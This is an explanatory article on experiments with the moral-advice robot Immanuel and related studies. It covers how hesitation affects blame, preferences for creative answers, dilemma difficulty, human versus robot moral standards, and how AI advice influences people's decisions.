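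Stellmach and Lindner expected hesitation to make Immanuel seem more human. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues had found that people blame a humanlike robot more than a mechanical-looking one for sacrificing one person to save several. They therefore predicted that people would blame the hesitant robot more and have a better impression of it, but that their views on the push itself would stay the same.

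The prediction about blame narrowly failed. The median rating was 4 in both groups. If hesitation had no effect, the chance of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be .052, just above the usual cut-off of .05.

Hesitation made little difference to the other answers. Of those who saw the confident robot, 73% said the push was wrong, compared with 77% of those who saw the hesitant one. The researchers had predicted this, but they calculated that their test had only a 6% chance of detecting such a small difference. A further test narrowly ruled out a difference of more than 20 percentage points, but they called their argument for that limit "rather weak". The confident robot scored 2.81 out of 5 for competence, 1.65 for warmth and 2.87 for morality, and the hesitant one scored within 0.01 of it on all three. Stellmach and Lindner suspected that people who found the verdict immoral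 had dismissed the robot's character whether or not it hesitated.

### The people who did not know the dilemma

Participants who knew the trolley problem might have made up their minds long ago and paid little attention to the robot, so Stellmach and Lindner reran the tests without the 27 who had heard of it. Among the remaining 53, the hesitant robot got a median blame rating of 5 and the confident one 3.5 (p = .029).

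This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the subgroup after the main test had failed. They had also asked about age, gender, education and previous contact with robots, and anyone who splits a sample in enough ways will find a group with a p-value below .05 by chance. Their reason for leaving people out is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had committed to it beforehand. The tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value to .058, which is above the .05 cut-off.

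The result also doesn't show that knowing the dilemma changes how people react to hesitation. To show this, the researchers would have to compare the effect of hesitation on people who knew the dilemma with its effect on people who didn't. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and only ten of the people who knew the dilemma saw the hesitant robot, which is too few for a useful one.

In a 2019 journal article, Stellmach and Lindner reported the same pattern in two experiments. People unfamiliar with the dilemma blamed the hesitant robot significantly more, while judgments of wrongness changed less. The second experiment makes a fluke less likely, particularly if the researchers decided in advance to analyze this subgroup that time. It also suggested a reason for the extra blame, since people found the hesitant robot more humanlike and this perception statistically accounted for the effect.

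That explanation is less certain than the difference in blame, because the researchers controlled whether the robot hesitated but not how humanlike each person found it. In their 2018 paper, they also suggested that a robot that pauses might seem to have thought about what it is doing. People tend to judge bad acts less harshly when they are done on impulse.

### Other experiments by the Freiburg group

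Immanuel also appeared in the 2019 experiment on creative answers. The method behind it first checks whether an ethical principle permits any of the available options. If it permits none, the robot can say that the choice makes no difference, or it can change the story until the principle permits an option, for example by delaying the train or adding another action. A person still has to model the changed story by hand, so the creativity that participants saw came from the team.

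Lindner and colleagues gave each of the 200 participants one of three stories: the lying dilemma, the coal-mine version of the trolley case, or a new one about a robot looking after a ten-year-old. The child wants to watch a film that all the other children have seen, but it is rated unsuitable for children under twelve and the child's parent has forbidden it. Everyone then watched Immanuel give four different answers and chose the one they preferred.

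| Preferred answer | Lying dilemma (73 people) | Coal mine (64) | Child and film (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 57 | 39 | 19 |
| Deontological | 9 | 4 | 31 |
| Utilitarian | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| Fatalistic | 3 | 9 | 2 |

In the lying dilemma, only 4 of 73 people preferred the utilitarian answer, which favors lying to Mr. Smith. It's unclear how many would accept the lie if the only alternative were to leave him unhealthy, because most people chose the creative answer, which avoids the bad outcomes that make the story a dilemma. They may have chosen it for its happier ending rather than for the robot's creativity.

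The experiment better supports the team's idea that moral views can give a robot a character, since 175 of the 200 participants said the four versions had different personalities. The story also affected which character people thought suited each role. In the child story, 28 of 63 people picked the deontological robot as the best advisor, but 39 picked the utilitarian one, which would show the film, as the best companion. 48 also picked the utilitarian robot as the most "principled", although it was willing to break the parent's rule. The participants may have understood the word differently from the researchers, or somebody may have mixed up the labels.

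The team had predicted that people would favor the deontological answer in the child story because of Wächter and Lindner's 2018 experiment on blame, in which people discussed dilemmas face to face with a robot. Those people were very unsure about the coal mine and the lie, but strongly preferred obeying the parent. The 2019 paper describes the robot only as "a conversational robot", but it was probably Immanuel. Together the two experiments suggest that people welcome a creative answer when they are unsure, though three stories are too few to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the stories' other differences.

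The group studied why some dilemmas feel harder than others, without using a robot. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare three dilemmas, two at a time, and say which was harder to decide. The first was the trolley case with the switch, and in the second, doctors could save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. In both, each option kills someone who would survive under the other. The third was the sinking boat, where the heaviest person dies whatever the crew does.

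The utilitarian and Pareto principles both require the crew to throw that person overboard. They disagree about the other two cases, where the Pareto principle permits either option. The team therefore expected people to find the boat case easier, and most did. The pregnancy case seemed harder than the boat case to 38 of 60 participants, and the trolley case seemed harder than the boat case to 44 of 60. Participants split 30 to 30 on whether the trolley or pregnancy case was harder. When they rated how much harder their chosen case was, the ratings did not differ significantly.

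The boat was the only dilemma of its kind in the experiment, so some other feature of that story could explain the result. The researchers also told participants to aim at saving lives, which makes the answer to the boat case more obvious. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) appears to report on the same 60 people rather than a replication. The theory does fit the lie to Mr. Smith, because the two principles disagree about that lie and people in the 2018 blame experiment were unsure about it.

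### Do people want robots to follow human morality?

If people expect different conduct from robots than from one another, a robot could correctly apply principles that philosophers developed for humans and still reach unsuitable answers.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarizes the best-known evidence, which comes from Malle's experiments. In 2015, Malle and colleagues asked people about a repairman or a robot who could divert a runaway train, killing one person to save several. People blamed the human more than the robot for diverting the train, and the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Later experiments, including one in Japan, consistently found that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing, but often found that they blame both about equally for acting.

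A machine's appearance also affects how people blame it. Malle, Scheutz, Forlizzi and Voiklis compared several kinds of machine in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). Only a mechanical-looking robot got more blame for doing nothing than for acting. People blamed humanlike robots, AI systems without a body, and humans more for acting. Immanuel is a printed face without a body, so it is hard to guess which pattern would apply to it. The researchers expected people's responses to change as robots and their portrayal in the media changed.

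Immanuel gives opinions and doesn't act on them, so the experiment that Starr and colleagues ran themselves is closer to its situation. Their 555 participants read about a repairman who asks an assistant, either human or robot, whether to divert the train. On a scale from 0 to 10, average blame for the assistant was as follows:

| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train | 3.30 | 4.16 |
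| Do not divert it | 3.39 | 5.26 |

People therefore blamed the robot more than the human overall, most clearly when it advised against diverting the train. They trusted either kind of assistant more when it advised saving the larger group. They trusted the human more on moral matters, but thought the robot was at least as capable.

These averages cover only participants who were willing to blame a robot for its advice. Of the 370 who read about a robot, 38.9% rejected the idea that one could deserve blame. Starr and colleagues excluded them, along with others who did not think advice was blameworthy or who divided the blame between the assistant and the repairman.

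People do not always prefer robots to make the utilitarian choice. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it, although a utilitarian who only counts lives would save the two. People in the train experiments may therefore have preferred utilitarian robots because the alternative was to stand by and let people die.

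The objection about different standards is most serious for a robot that acts. Immanuel's makers wanted it to reason with people, and it can do that without sharing their standards. For example, someone might think a care robot may tell a lie that would be wrong for a nurse to tell. That view is worth examining, and Immanuel can ask the person why they hold it.

But the objection still applies, because the liar in Mr. Smith's story is itself a robot. HERA's causal agency models don't record whether the agent is a human or a machine, so a user who thinks the difference matters would have to express it indirectly, by changing how bad the lie is in the model.

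Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. A robot that leaves the decision to its listener avoids this objection, but it may still influence that decision.

### Advice from newer systems

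Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions, handles a much wider range of them than Immanuel. In an experiment published in 2026, people questioned it through either a humanlike robot or a web page. Both versions scored highly for morality and moral competence, but fell short because they didn't justify their answers. Participants considered the system trustworthy but were hesitant to rely on such systems in future. This supports Immanuel's makers' decision to have it give reasons, though it doesn't show that people would find its particular reasons satisfying.

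In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) tested how far advice changes moral decisions. In four studies, AI and human advice had about the same influence. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, deontological advice made deontological choices more common, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice, people went by its content and how helpful it seemed, not by who had given it.

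Wolff's fourth study is the closest to the RO-MAN study. Participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their first choice if the advice opposed it, especially if that choice was utilitarian and the dilemma involved a sacrifice. In everyday dilemmas, this effect was less limited to utilitarian choices.

This may explain the change in certainty in the RO-MAN study. If objections unsettle utilitarian choices more easily, the utilitarian-leaning participants may have lost confidence when Immanuel disagreed. The comparison is loose, because Wolff measured changed decisions and the Freiburg team measured certainty. A lie about exercise is also closer to an everyday dilemma than to a sacrificial one.

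Wolff concludes that people use advice as a shortcut to save effort. If so, a robot might not help people examine their own views, since they could just adopt its opinion. But the advice in the first study came with an explanation, and people in the fourth were more likely to change their minds if they found the advice helpful, so some may have thought about the reasons and found them convincing. Immanuel's request for a justification could encourage this, because a person who has to defend a view can't simply accept or ignore the robot's.

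### Reasons that a listener can check

Today's chatbots can supply the justifications that Delphi lacked for almost any story. Unlike theirs, Immanuel's explanations come from the same causal model and principle that produced the verdict, so a user can test them by changing a value in HERA, such as that of Mr. Smith's false belief, and running the program again.

A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its verdict. The explanation may mention honesty and Mr. Smith's dignity and sound reasonable, yet leave out what decided the verdict, such as the wording of the question. A user can test the explanation by changing a detail it cites and asking again. The explanation was at best incomplete if the verdict stays the same, and even if the verdict changes, which shows that the detail mattered, other influences may remain hidden. With HERA, a user can read the whole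 list of values, equations and intentions.

This advantage covers only Immanuel's reasoning, not how it delivers its verdicts. If Stellmach and Lindner's 2019 result holds, people new to the dilemma blamed Immanuel more because it hesitated, even though the researchers had scripted the hesitation and it had no connection with the robot's reasons.
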